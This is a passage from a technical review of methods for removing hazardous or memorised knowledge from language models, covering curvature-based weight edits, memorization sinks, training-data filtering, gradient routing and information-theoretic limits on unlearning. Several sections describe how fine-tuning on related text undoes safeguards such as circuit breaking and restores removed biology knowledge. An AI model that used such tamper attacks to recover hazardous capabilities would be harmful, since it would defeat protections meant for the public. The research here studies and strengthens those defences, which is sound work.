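The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, then sets the rest to zero. Suppose the output patterns have strengths 4 and 1 and the input patterns have strengths 3 and 1. Multiplying each output strength by each input strength gives four components with curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. To keep 60 percent of the curvature, the edit keeps only the first component. Merullo and colleagues used this 60 percent threshold on two matrices in each of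 three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. The edit needs no forget set, although they did use examples of memorised text to choose the layers.

Before the edit, the model could recite nearly all of the test passages, continuing each for 48 tokens without an error. Afterwards, it could recite only 3.4 percent of them and 16.1 percent of a separate set of historical quotations. A competing method that trains on a forget set did almost as well on the passages, at 6.0 percent, but the model could still recite 60 percent of the quotations. Other abilities declined by very different amounts.

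| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Much of this fits the view that isolated facts can be removed but general skills cannot. The model lost some facts but could still reason and use facts it was given. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78 percent of its original value for the link between a company and its chief executive, but hardly changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city.

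The separation is a matter of degree, however, because memorised text and other text both use flat and sharply curved input patterns. In one layer, the flattest half of the patterns responded 23 percent more strongly to memorised text, and the most sharply curved tenth responded 26 percent more strongly to other text. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts such text, from 19.0 to 22.8. Merullo and colleagues expect that the memories may resurface with further training and do not claim to have removed them fully.

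### Why arithmetic is awkward for the view

The edit reduced arithmetic performance more than factual recall, which should not have happened if it removed facts and spared rules such as addition. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the score fell from 67.5 to 44.7 percent. In one problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word up to the final sum, then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

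Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations. A model of this size may have memorised many sums instead of learning one rule. Or it may calculate with a real method that depends on precise directions in the weights, which few other tasks use. Their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The first explanation would preserve the division between facts and skills, but only by counting arithmetic as fact. Subject matter alone would then not be enough to tell which category a piece of knowledge belongs to. The second explanation is a stronger objection to the division, because it means that the flat directions can include a real skill. Average curvature reflects how widely the training text uses a direction, whether the direction carries a rule or a fact. That would also explain why common facts survived. It may be better to distinguish knowledge that many inputs use from knowledge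 that few do, in which case a narrow dangerous skill could be easier to separate than a famous fact.

A follow-up study by Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, found further limits. It computed curvature exactly, layer by layer, in a small image classifier trained to memorise 500 images of noise with random labels. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 or so most curved directions gave near-maximum accuracy on real pictures, while the network got fewer than 30 percent of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on real and noise images rose and fell together. A simple mathematical model in the paper shows that weak but useful features can end up among the noise, where the edit removes them too.

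Bernstein and colleagues stress that this kind of edit is not unlearning, because it removes memories in bulk and nobody can choose which ones. They also tried to delete individual images by removing the directions each image was most sensitive to. Removing nine directions for one noise image cut accuracy across all the noise images from 100 to about 76 percent. Learning one noise image does not help a network learn another, yet their memories overlapped in the weights, much like two numbers stored as their sum and difference. The researchers still see their work as support for "intelligent yet ignorant" models, which can reason but lack particular information.

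### How ordinary training spreads memories

Memorised noise images and random strings are the easiest to tell apart from general knowledge. Real documents share grammar, vocabulary and subject matter with the rest of a model's training data. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested whether this overlap makes memorised text harder to remove. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories plus another 100 repeated 128 times each. In a comparison run, they attached random tokens to the repeated stories. They then tried to find the neurons responsible for the memorised text and switch them off.

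One method of finding neurons removed the random tokens very effectively. It was less successful on the natural stories, and removing them did more harm to the model's predictions on new stories. The researchers also prove, for a simplified linear network, that training will not settle on a solution that keeps the memory separate from the general features, because training favours small weights and reusing existing features takes less weight than building new ones.

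They explain the spreading by a cycle of learning and forgetting. Each time a repeated story appears in training, the model learns it a little better. Updates from other stories then partly erase it, and the next repetition restores it by changing the weights in whatever direction the gradient then points. Over many rounds, the memory spreads through the network.

Memorization sinks are meant to break this cycle. In their small models, Ghosal and colleagues set aside 30 percent of the MLP neurons as sinks. Each sequence has an identification number that switches on the same subset of sinks whenever the sequence appears, while the remaining neurons are active for every sequence. Other sequences disturb a given sink less often, so the details of a repeated text can build up there, while general patterns still accumulate in the shared neurons. After training, the developer switches off all the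 sinks.

An earlier, simpler scheme sent updates from repeated text to one group of neurons and all other updates to another, much as selective gradient masking does. It failed because the model learned more slowly and the two groups came to depend on each other, so removing one still did damage. With sinks, a small model predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one. Its loss on the repeated stories rose to about 66 percent of the loss of a model that had never memorised them. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, sinks closed at least half the gap between the losses on repeated and new stories.

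This removal is only partial, and Ghosal and colleagues have not tested it against someone determined to extract the text. The method also needs to recognise repeated documents. It tolerated errors in 10 percent of the identification numbers but worked much less well with errors in half. Still, sinks partly separate memories of natural text, so these memories can be separable in principle even if ordinary training leaves them badly mixed with everything else, a distinction the view tends to blur.

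### What the view predicts for hazards

The view predicts that a developer should be able to remove dangerous knowledge such as a particular gene sequence or synthesis recipe without wider damage, but not competence in chemistry or coding. DNA has four letters, so an arbitrary sequence of 1,000 letters carries 2,000 bits, which nothing else in the model could supply. General chemistry supports medicine, cooking and materials science, so a model without it would be worse at all three.

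Real hazardous knowledge is rarely so arbitrary. Related genes resemble each other, so a model that knows a gene's relatives may need far fewer than 2,000 bits to fill in the missing one. Much of a recipe follows from ordinary chemistry, so removing it takes away only the details that don't, which may be just a few quantities and temperatures. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how hard those details are to find by experiment or in a library.

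The prediction about competence is hard to check against the curvature study. After the edit, OLMo-2's score on the chemistry questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 16.3 to 12.0 percent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26. Chemistry questions require recalling constants and doing calculations as well as understanding principles, and the edit harms both recall and calculation. The chemistry score was also not far above chance before the edit, since most questions on the test have ten options.

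A sharper test would be to train the model on related chemistry texts after the removal. Those texts do not contain the arbitrary part of a recipe, so if the model recovers that part, the weights must still have held it. Competence in chemistry should return whether or not the removal worked, since ordinary chemistry texts are enough to teach it again.

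## The view that the limit comes from how models are trained

Memorization sinks keep repeated stories apart from general knowledge because the developer decides, during training, which neurons may store the stories. Some researchers take a similar approach to whole subjects. They think a network mixes hazardous knowledge with everything else because ordinary training doesn't prevent it, and that training differently can avoid much of the mixing. Lee partly agrees, since he says developers can keep a network from learning a capability. But if a modest change to training produces a network from which a subject can be removed with little damage to other knowledge, then the entanglement results from the usual training procedure, and compression doesn't make it unavoidable.

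A developer can filter hazardous text out of the training data, or keep the text but restrict which weights it can change.

### Filtering the training data

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data could keep them from learning the biology in the WMDP benchmark. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more instructions and specialist material than the rest.

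Their filter has two stages. The first searches each training document for key terms, such as "pathogen", that the team used a language model to extract from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, which were more than 90 percent of the total, pass without further checks. A small classifier processes the rest and rejects those that look hazardous. Because it processed so few documents, the classifier used only 0.83 percent as much compute as training the model.

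The strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more key terms, which came to 8.42 percent of the main data and 9.36 percent of the final portion. The weak filter treated the main data the same way, but in the final portion it dropped only the documents that the classifier also flagged, which came to 4.96 percent.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests outside biology. Their ignorance of hazardous biology was harder to measure, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the WMDP questions. The team therefore also used a version that hides the answer options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models scored at chance on that version.

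The team then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text. Wikipedia text is very unlikely to have taught the models the missing biology, so circuit breaking had probably left that knowledge in the weights.

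Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, so they lacked particular facts but could still understand biology texts. A model with a search tool might find the facts itself, although anyone with such a tool could also read the papers directly. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models blocked them from using the abstracts, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

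Filtering whole documents is imprecise because an otherwise harmless page can contain a dangerous sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and biology as the related subject to preserve, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked each medical token, and the training program replaced it with a blank. The largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, while its performance fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in more distant subjects.

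Estimates of how much longer filtering lasts than unlearning vary widely. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, relearning medicine took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* also used document filtering to get its tenfold advantage, but it covered a different subject, used larger models and measured performance with test questions instead of loss.

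How fast a model relearns something also doesn't prove whether the knowledge was present or absent beforehand. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear. They also prove that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it immediately. Suppose the right answer is always x, the model's output is a × x, and the developer releases it with a set to 0. The output is 0 whatever x is, yet a single training step can set a to 1. They conclude that removing information cannot by itself certify resistance to fine-tuning, although filtering may still be useful. A record of the filtered model's training data, together with an estimate of what the filter missed, is better evidence of whether the knowledge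 is absent.

### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and others proposed in 2024, trains the network on the unwanted text but directs what it learns into a part of the network that the developer can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM).

Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In the main experiment, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text, and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. All the other weights are shared. Each training example has one of three effects, depending on its label.

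| Label on the example | Weights active during prediction | Weights that the example changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | All | Reserved only |
| Definitely something else | Shared only | Shared only |
| None | All | Reserved and shared |

For an example of the unwanted subject, the training program computes the gradient for every weight, then sets the gradients of the shared weights to zero before the update. For an example known to be about something else, it sets the reserved weights to zero while the model predicts. This teaches the shared weights to work without the reserved ones, which guards against the mutual dependence that Ghosal and colleagues found in an earlier scheme. Most text has no label and trains the whole network normally. When training ends, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

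The classifier will miss some examples of the unwanted subject, and these stay in the unlabelled text. What the network learns from them still tends to collect in the reserved weights, an effect researchers call absorption. Labelled examples have already trained those weights on the subject, so they supply much of the prediction when a missed example arrives. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the reserved weights already contribute 0.9. The remaining error is 0.1, so under a squared-error loss the shared weights receive a tenth of the gradient they would have received if the reserved weights had contributed nothing.

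Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After the deletion, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7 percent of the unlabeled text had leaked into the shared weights. By this measure, all the text that a filter misses leaks. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, and in the largest it stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabeled.

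The explanation for absorption is incomplete, however. Unlabelled Spanish changed the reserved weights much more than English did, but it changed the shared weights nearly as much as English did. The researchers suspect that the direction of these changes matters as well as their size.

They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. They used labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so the labeling errors were realistic, such as biological facts in articles about medicine. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment.

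They express damage as a compute penalty. A penalty of 6 percent means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 6 percent less compute.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn | Penalty on general knowledge | Penalty on neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens | – | – |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million | −10% | 7% |
| Filtering out biology and its neighbours | 92 million | −15% | 67% |
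| SGTM | 92 million | 5–6% | 38% |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because they read more general text in place of what the filter removed.

The training set held only about 137 million tokens of biology. Relearning the subject took about a tenth as much biology text after RMU and about two-thirds as much after SGTM, so the SGTM model had probably kept little biology. A general decline in the model could also slow relearning, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at about the same level of general knowledge. The SGTM model recovered faster at first, which suggests that some of its biology was only superficially removed, but it took about as long overall as the model trained without biology articles.

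### Tests with larger models

A model with 254 million parameters is tiny by current standards. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Each layer has a small added module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on virology always updates the virology module, and about half the time it also updates the shared weights. After training, the developer can switch any combination of modules on or off, for example leaving virology on for a vaccine laboratory and off for the public.

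At every size, the modular models stayed close to models trained on filtered data, and a single training run replaced five. The difference between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size on the removed subjects but remained small on everything else. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on virology text mostly by learning English, which they could learn just as well from other text, whereas large models learn more that is specific to virology. The growing difference counts against the premise that hazardous knowledge consists of reused parts, since a larger model should then be better at assembling the missing subject from what it had learned elsewhere.

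They also tested the method with half the labels missing. The modular model then did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, while a model trained on filtered data did as well as one 85 percent of the way through. Absorption evidently helps, but an ordinary model has already learned a lot by the 60 percent point.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) later applied gradient routing to still larger models, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, and 32 billion in fine-tuning. The targets were unwanted behaviours, so these experiments show that the method works at that size, but not that knowledge can be separated there.

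It is also uncertain whether the favourable trends will continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a hazardous skill from the few examples a filter misses. If so, filtering would become more effective with model size only up to a point.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with active suppression. Once every 50 training steps, it uses gradient ascent to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter removed. In a model with about a billion parameters, this raised the amount of medical text needed to match an unfiltered model from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million. This is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01 percent of the text the model was trained on.

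The figure for filtering alone, 100,000 tokens, is a bigger problem for this view. It is hard to reconcile with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, even allowing for the smaller model. Part of the difference may come from the measure, which was the loss on medical papers. A model can lower that loss by learning the style of the papers without learning much medicine.

### Practical objections

Both methods require the developer to name the hazard before training starts. If someone discovers a new danger afterwards, the developer must retrain the model or fall back on unlearning. Modules reduce this problem a little, because a developer can reserve space for many subjects that might turn out to be dangerous, though only for those somebody has thought of. Roland and colleagues tested up to 20 topics in a small model trained on children's stories, and its general performance held steady.

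Labelling documents accurately is another difficulty, though running the classifier takes little compute. Shilov and colleagues report that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98 percent of hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous, so most of what such a filter removes is harmless. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then gets worse at other subjects. Rathi and Radford also got their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, which the developer of the most capable model can't do.

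Even with perfect labels, it would be unclear what should happen to related subjects. Removing only the biology articles from Wikipedia set the model back by 7 percent on medicine, chemistry and the environment, presumably because biology helps with all three. Roland and colleagues concede that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate the two cleanly by any method.

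Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect this is because helping with a weapon requires precise facts, while being rude does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

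What developers publish makes it hard to judge how well any of this works in commercial models. Rathi and Radford say that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers they looked at had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a little more specific. Its developer removed duplicate text, sexual and similar content, and some kinds of personal data, but left targeted detection of individual harms to future training runs.

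### Consequences for the existence and damage claims

The models in *Deep Ignorance* come close to refuting the claim that no suitable weights exist, since they kept their general abilities but scored at chance on hazardous biology when the prompt left out the answer options. The evidence is weaker for the harmless subjects nearest the hazard, where several of these studies found some loss. But a compute penalty of 7 percent means that a model learns more slowly, and longer training on medicine and chemistry might make up the loss. If so, suitable weights exist but take more training to reach. None of these studies trained its models for long enough to test this, and the result may differ for subjects that overlap more with the hazard.

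The damage claim is weaker, at least for general knowledge. Setting a few reserved weights to zero in a trained network takes almost no compute. Roland and colleagues gradually reduced a module's contribution to zero, and the model lost the subject while its core performance stayed the same. Training can evidently control how entangled a network is. The experiment that varied entanglement while keeping the data fixed used SGTM.

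In the Wikipedia result, however, the SGTM model was already poor at biology before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85 percent. It had little biology to lose, so the method worked much like a filter. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons and let biology text change some of the shared weights, the penalty was 30 percent before the deletion and 88 percent after it, with little harm to other subjects. This second result is better evidence against the damage claim, because the model had learned a fair amount of biology and then lost most of it.

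It also suggests that compression still matters. A network barely learned biology when it had to store the subject in its own small compartment, and learned much more once biology could share weights with other subjects. SGTM's penalty was also far larger on neighbouring subjects than on general knowledge. This would be expected if sharing saves the most space where subjects overlap the most, but the reserved weights may also have absorbed some medicine, which was then deleted with them. Developers can avoid much of the entanglement, but only by using more compute or losing some neighbouring knowledge.

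Both methods also require preparation before training. For a model that has already been trained on the hazardous text and has no reserved weights, they amount to training a new model, which is roughly what Lee says durable removal requires.

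## What Kolmogorov complexity and description length imply about removal

All three views appeal to compression, but none includes a calculation of how much hazardous knowledge a compressed model has to keep. Kolmogorov complexity makes a rough calculation possible. Let H be the hazardous knowledge and R the knowledge to retain, both written as bit strings. K(H) is then the number of bits needed to describe H alone, and K(H|R) is the number still needed once R is known.

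### Dividing the bits between H and R

The shortest description of H and R together follows a chain rule:

K(H,R) ≈ K(R) + K(H|R).

The left side can't be much larger than the right, because a program can output both strings by first producing R and then using R to produce H. It is harder to show that no program does much better, which Kolmogorov and Levin proved, according to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains that the rule in this form holds only up to an error that grows with the logarithm of the complexities, and that no proof can remove this error. If R takes 30 billion bits, the logarithm is about 35, so the error is small compared with thousands of bits.

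The information that H and R share is K(H) − K(H|R), the number of bits that having R saves in describing H. *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) uses this definition and notes that having H saves the same number of bits in describing R, up to the same kind of error.

These works do not discuss unlearning. The chain rule is an established theorem, but applying it to H and R in the three cases below is an inference, not a published result. In each case H takes 10,000 bits to describe on its own.

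| Hazardous knowledge | Bits needed once R is known | Bits shared with R |
|---|---|---|
| A random key | 10,000 | 0 |
| A list that a short program computes from R | At most 200 | At least 9,800 |
| A protocol that partly follows from R | 3,000 | 7,000 |

The key comes from 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, so nothing in R helps describe it. A model of R alone contains almost no information about the key, and a developer can remove all 10,000 bits.

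For the list, suppose that R includes a table of the properties of many chemical compounds, and that H names the ones that meet some condition. A 200-bit program can go through the table and print the list. At most 200 bits then separate a model that has only R from one that has both. (Two hundred bits is only 25 bytes, so the choice of programming language could change the figure a lot. The safe conclusion is that the gap is tiny.)

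Of the laboratory protocol's 10,000 bits, 7,000 come from ordinary chemistry and 3,000 specify arbitrary quantities and temperatures. A developer can remove those 3,000, but any model that keeps all of R also keeps the 7,000 from ordinary chemistry.

### Existence, damage and restoration

The shortest program for R is a model that keeps everything in R. If R does not determine H, this model lacks at least part of H, so the existence claim is false. For the list, the claim is false only technically, because the model lacks just 200 bits, which anyone who knows the condition could supply. If R fully determines H, every model that keeps R also contains the information in H.

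If a network can learn R together with any 10,000-bit key, then some setting of its weights holds R and a different key, chosen independently. Those weights contain almost no information about the original key and do just as well on R. For the key, this answers the objection that the shortest program for R is not a neural network, and that a particular kind of network might be unable to hold R without H. The same argument applies to the arbitrary quantities in the protocol.

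A developer might want the model to contain no information about H at all, including the part that R shares. Some damage is then unavoidable, and the theory gives a minimum. For any model M,

K(R|M) ≥ (bits R shares with H) − (bits M shares with H),

up to a logarithmic error. The left side is the number of bits of R that M has lost. The inequality is a standard one for Shannon's measure of information, and *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a theorem that carries all such linear inequalities over to Kolmogorov complexity. So a model with no information about the protocol has lost at least 7,000 bits of R, while one that still shares 5,000 bits with the protocol may have lost only 2,000. For the random key, the minimum is zero.

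The damage claim is therefore true of shared information and false of the rest, at least if the developer can use any method. But the number of bits is a poor measure of damage, because even seven thousand bits, less than a millionth of 30 billion, could contain a rule of chemistry on which thousands of harmless answers depend.

Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, study the same conflict using Shannon's measure, which is easier to work with because it is an average over a probability distribution. Their method minimises a weighted sum of the useful information lost and the unwanted information that remains. The developer chooses the weighting, and so decides how much usefulness to give up.

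K(H|R) also limits how much information an attacker needs to restore H. Given a model that has R, there is a 3,000-bit program that produces the whole protocol, which is 375 bytes, or a few sentences of text. Fine-tuning may need far more data than this, because training is not an ideal decoder. The limit is also little help to an attacker who doesn't know the missing quantities, since writing the program requires them. The list's missing 200 bits, however, may just be an obvious question to ask of the table, in which case deleting the list provides no protection.

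### Where the bits are stored

All of this holds regardless of where a model stores information. If a file contains R followed by H, cutting off the end removes H and leaves R intact. Suppose a fixed, reversible program then scrambles the original file so that every output bit depends on many input bits. The file's Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most about the length of that program, which could be a few hundred bits, but cutting off the end of the scrambled file ruins both H and R.

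A short description therefore doesn't imply that knowledge is spread out or that it sits in one place. Lee's argument needs evidence beyond compression theory that networks store knowledge in a way that makes removing it harmful. The experiments on entanglement provide some.

A compressed archive shows how shared storage can make removal laborious but not impossible. Suppose an archive holds two documents of 10,000 characters each that share a 7,000-character passage. The compression program stores the first document in full. For the second, it stores the 3,000 new characters and a pointer to the shared passage, so the archive takes up about 13,000 characters.

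Deleting the second document is easy, because someone can cut off its 3,000 characters and the pointer. Deleting the first in the same way ruins the second, whose pointer now refers to missing text. To delete the first safely, someone has to unpack the second document and compress it again on its own. The new archive holds 10,000 characters, and the second document's content is unchanged.

So a clean archive exists and the removal does no damage, but one of the two deletions requires recompression, depending on the order in which the program read the documents. The archive's designer can avoid this by compressing each file separately, as the common ZIP format does. Deleting one file then leaves the others readable, but the archive has to store the shared passage twice. Reserving weights for a hazardous subject during training involves a similar trade-off.

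An archive program can recover every document exactly, but nobody knows how to unpack a network into separate pieces of knowledge. The nearest equivalents to unpacking are retraining on the retained data and training a new network to imitate the old one. Knowing that a clean model exists is little help to someone who has neither the retained data nor the compute. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* concerns developers who have only the trained model and the forget set.

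### Are trained networks close to their shortest description?

The argument from compression is strongest if training produces something close to the shortest description. Much of the support for this idea comes from work on generalization, which is how well a network does on data it has not seen. Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978, and later researchers used it to explain why networks with millions of weights don't simply memorise their training data.

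Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, presents a bound of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(K(h|A) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where h is the trained network, A is its architecture and n is the number of training examples. Take a million examples and δ = 0.01. If the network has a description of 10,000 bits, its error on new data is at most about 6 percentage points above its training error. If the shortest description takes 100,000 bits, the margin is about 19 points. Nobody can calculate K, so Wilson puts the size of a compressed file in its place. The file can only be longer than the shortest description, so the bound still holds.

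Under the bound, a network with a short description and a low training error will do well on new data. An argument against unlearning would need the claim that a network that does well on new data is close to its shortest description, which does not follow from the bound.

There is good evidence that networks at least prefer simple patterns. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 generate sequences of numbers and found that it was exponentially more likely to produce those with shorter generating rules. Untrained language models with random weights had the same preference. Wilson adds that larger networks can take less total memory to store after training than smaller ones, and calls the reason an open question.

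But a preference for simplicity is much weaker than reaching the minimum description length. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes simplicity as one of many biases that networks probably have. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any method of prediction corresponds to some measure of description length, and so has some kind of simplicity bias. Marty and colleagues found that their networks followed the choices of an optimal compressor, but that compressor is an idealised learner, and their test gave the networks only a few clues to choose from.

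Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how far a stored network can be from a short description of its training labels. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, but only the sender has the labels. Sending the labels without a model takes 50,000 × log2 10, or about 166,000 bits. Sending a trained network first, with 32 bits for each weight, takes more than 428 million bits.

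A method called prequential coding does far better. The sender transmits a first batch of labels, and both parties train identical networks on it. The sender then uses the network's predictions to compress the next batch, both parties train again, and so on to the end. The whole message takes 45,300 bits, after which the receiver has every label and can train the same final network as the sender. The file of weights is thus more than 9,000 times as long as a message that yields a network of about the same accuracy. (The receiver does need the pictures, the training program and a good deal of computing time.)

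Every bit of that message encodes a label. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of the message also describes the network. They take its length and subtract the number of bits the trained network would need to encode the same labels. For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, they prove that this difference is, on average, at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. The excess description length of Donoway and colleagues is similar but uses the loss on test data. The message therefore contains enough information to rebuild the weights, but no identifiable part of it describes any single weight.

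Language models also have descriptions much shorter than their files. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes a code in which a student model trains on samples of its own text selected by a stronger teacher. The code records only the teacher's selections. It uses about 1 bit per parameter for models whose size and training data make the best use of a given amount of compute. Developers commonly store 16 bits per parameter, and Morris and colleagues estimated that small models could hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Requential Coding* also notes that larger networks may compute even simpler functions, but that this gets harder to demonstrate as networks grow.

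Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, looked for structure in the weights. They rounded each weight to a whole number, wrote it in binary and compared the bits at each position, across all the weights, with random bits. In five image classifiers examined at 16 bits per weight, most of the structure was in the top five bits, and the lowest bits looked random. Rounding the weights to four to six bits did little harm to accuracy. During training, the estimated complexity fell as networks learned and rose when one began to overfit.

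These estimates can miss larger patterns because the method cuts the bits into four-by-four blocks and looks up each block's complexity in a table. The method also can't detect the short description that any network has in principle, which consists of the training data, the training program and the seed that generated the random starting weights. Bits that look random may come from that seed.

Still, the stored weights are much longer than they need to be. An editor may have room to add an exception for H without displacing anything in R, which weakens the argument that removing H from a compressed model will damage R. But the spare room could also make removal harder, because it could hold several copies of H. We can't tell from description length alone which effect is larger.

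### Knowledge that takes too long to compute

Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program runs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and a learning algorithm, both short. Let R include the rules of chess and let H be AlphaZero's skill. Then K(H|R) is small, because a short program can rerun the training. By this measure, any model that knows the rules already contains nearly all of the skill, even if it plays like a beginner.

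Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length and ignores its running time, so a 200-bit program that finishes in a second counts the same as one that needs thousands of machines for a week. Removing the list of compounds achieves nothing if an attacker can recompute it in a second, but it might keep the knowledge from most attackers if recomputing it takes thousands of machines for a week.

The measure can count H as almost entirely present even when nobody could recover it. Suppose a developer replaced H inside a model with an encrypted copy and then destroyed the 256-bit key. By this measure, the model would lack only a few hundred bits, because a short decryption program and the key would recover H. But nobody could search through 2^256 keys. Finzi and colleagues prove a related result about pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short seed into a long sequence. The sequence has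 low Kolmogorov complexity because the seed and the generator describe it, but to any observer with realistic limits on computing time it is almost as unpredictable as coin tosses. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

The calculation for H and R can't simply be repeated with a time limit on the programs, because the chain rule then no longer holds in general. Finzi and colleagues prove, again under a standard cryptographic assumption, that describing X and then Y within a time limit can take more bits than describing Y and then X. They also define a time-limited measure called epiplexity, which is the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within a fixed amount of computing time.

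Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard. Someone who knows the primes needs no additional bits to write down the product, but knowing the product gives someone with limited time almost no help in finding the primes. Finzi and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in a language model trained on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes step by step under a simple rule. The model learned to predict the later state from the earlier one as well as possible, but it never reached the best possible performance when predicting the earlier state from the later one.

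The figures of 3,000 and 7,000 bits for the protocol therefore apply to an attacker with unlimited time. R may reveal much less about H to a real attacker than the shared information suggests. The theory is thus more useful for showing what removal cannot achieve in principle than for judging how safe a model is afterwards.

### Proving that knowledge is gone

Anyone can prove that a string has a short description by producing one. Suppose a developer says that a model M has lost a random 10,000-bit key, and a critic then writes a program of under 500 bits that extracts the key from M. Other people can run the program and check. Grünwald and Vitányi show that fewer than one in 2^k strings have a description more than k bits shorter than the string itself. If M had kept no information about the key, the probability that such a short program existed would be below 2^−9,500, so M must have kept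 some.

A short recovery of the protocol would be harder to interpret. It would show that an attacker can get the protocol from the model, which is what matters for safety. But it might not show that the unlearning method left anything behind, because more of the protocol may follow from ordinary chemistry than anyone realised.

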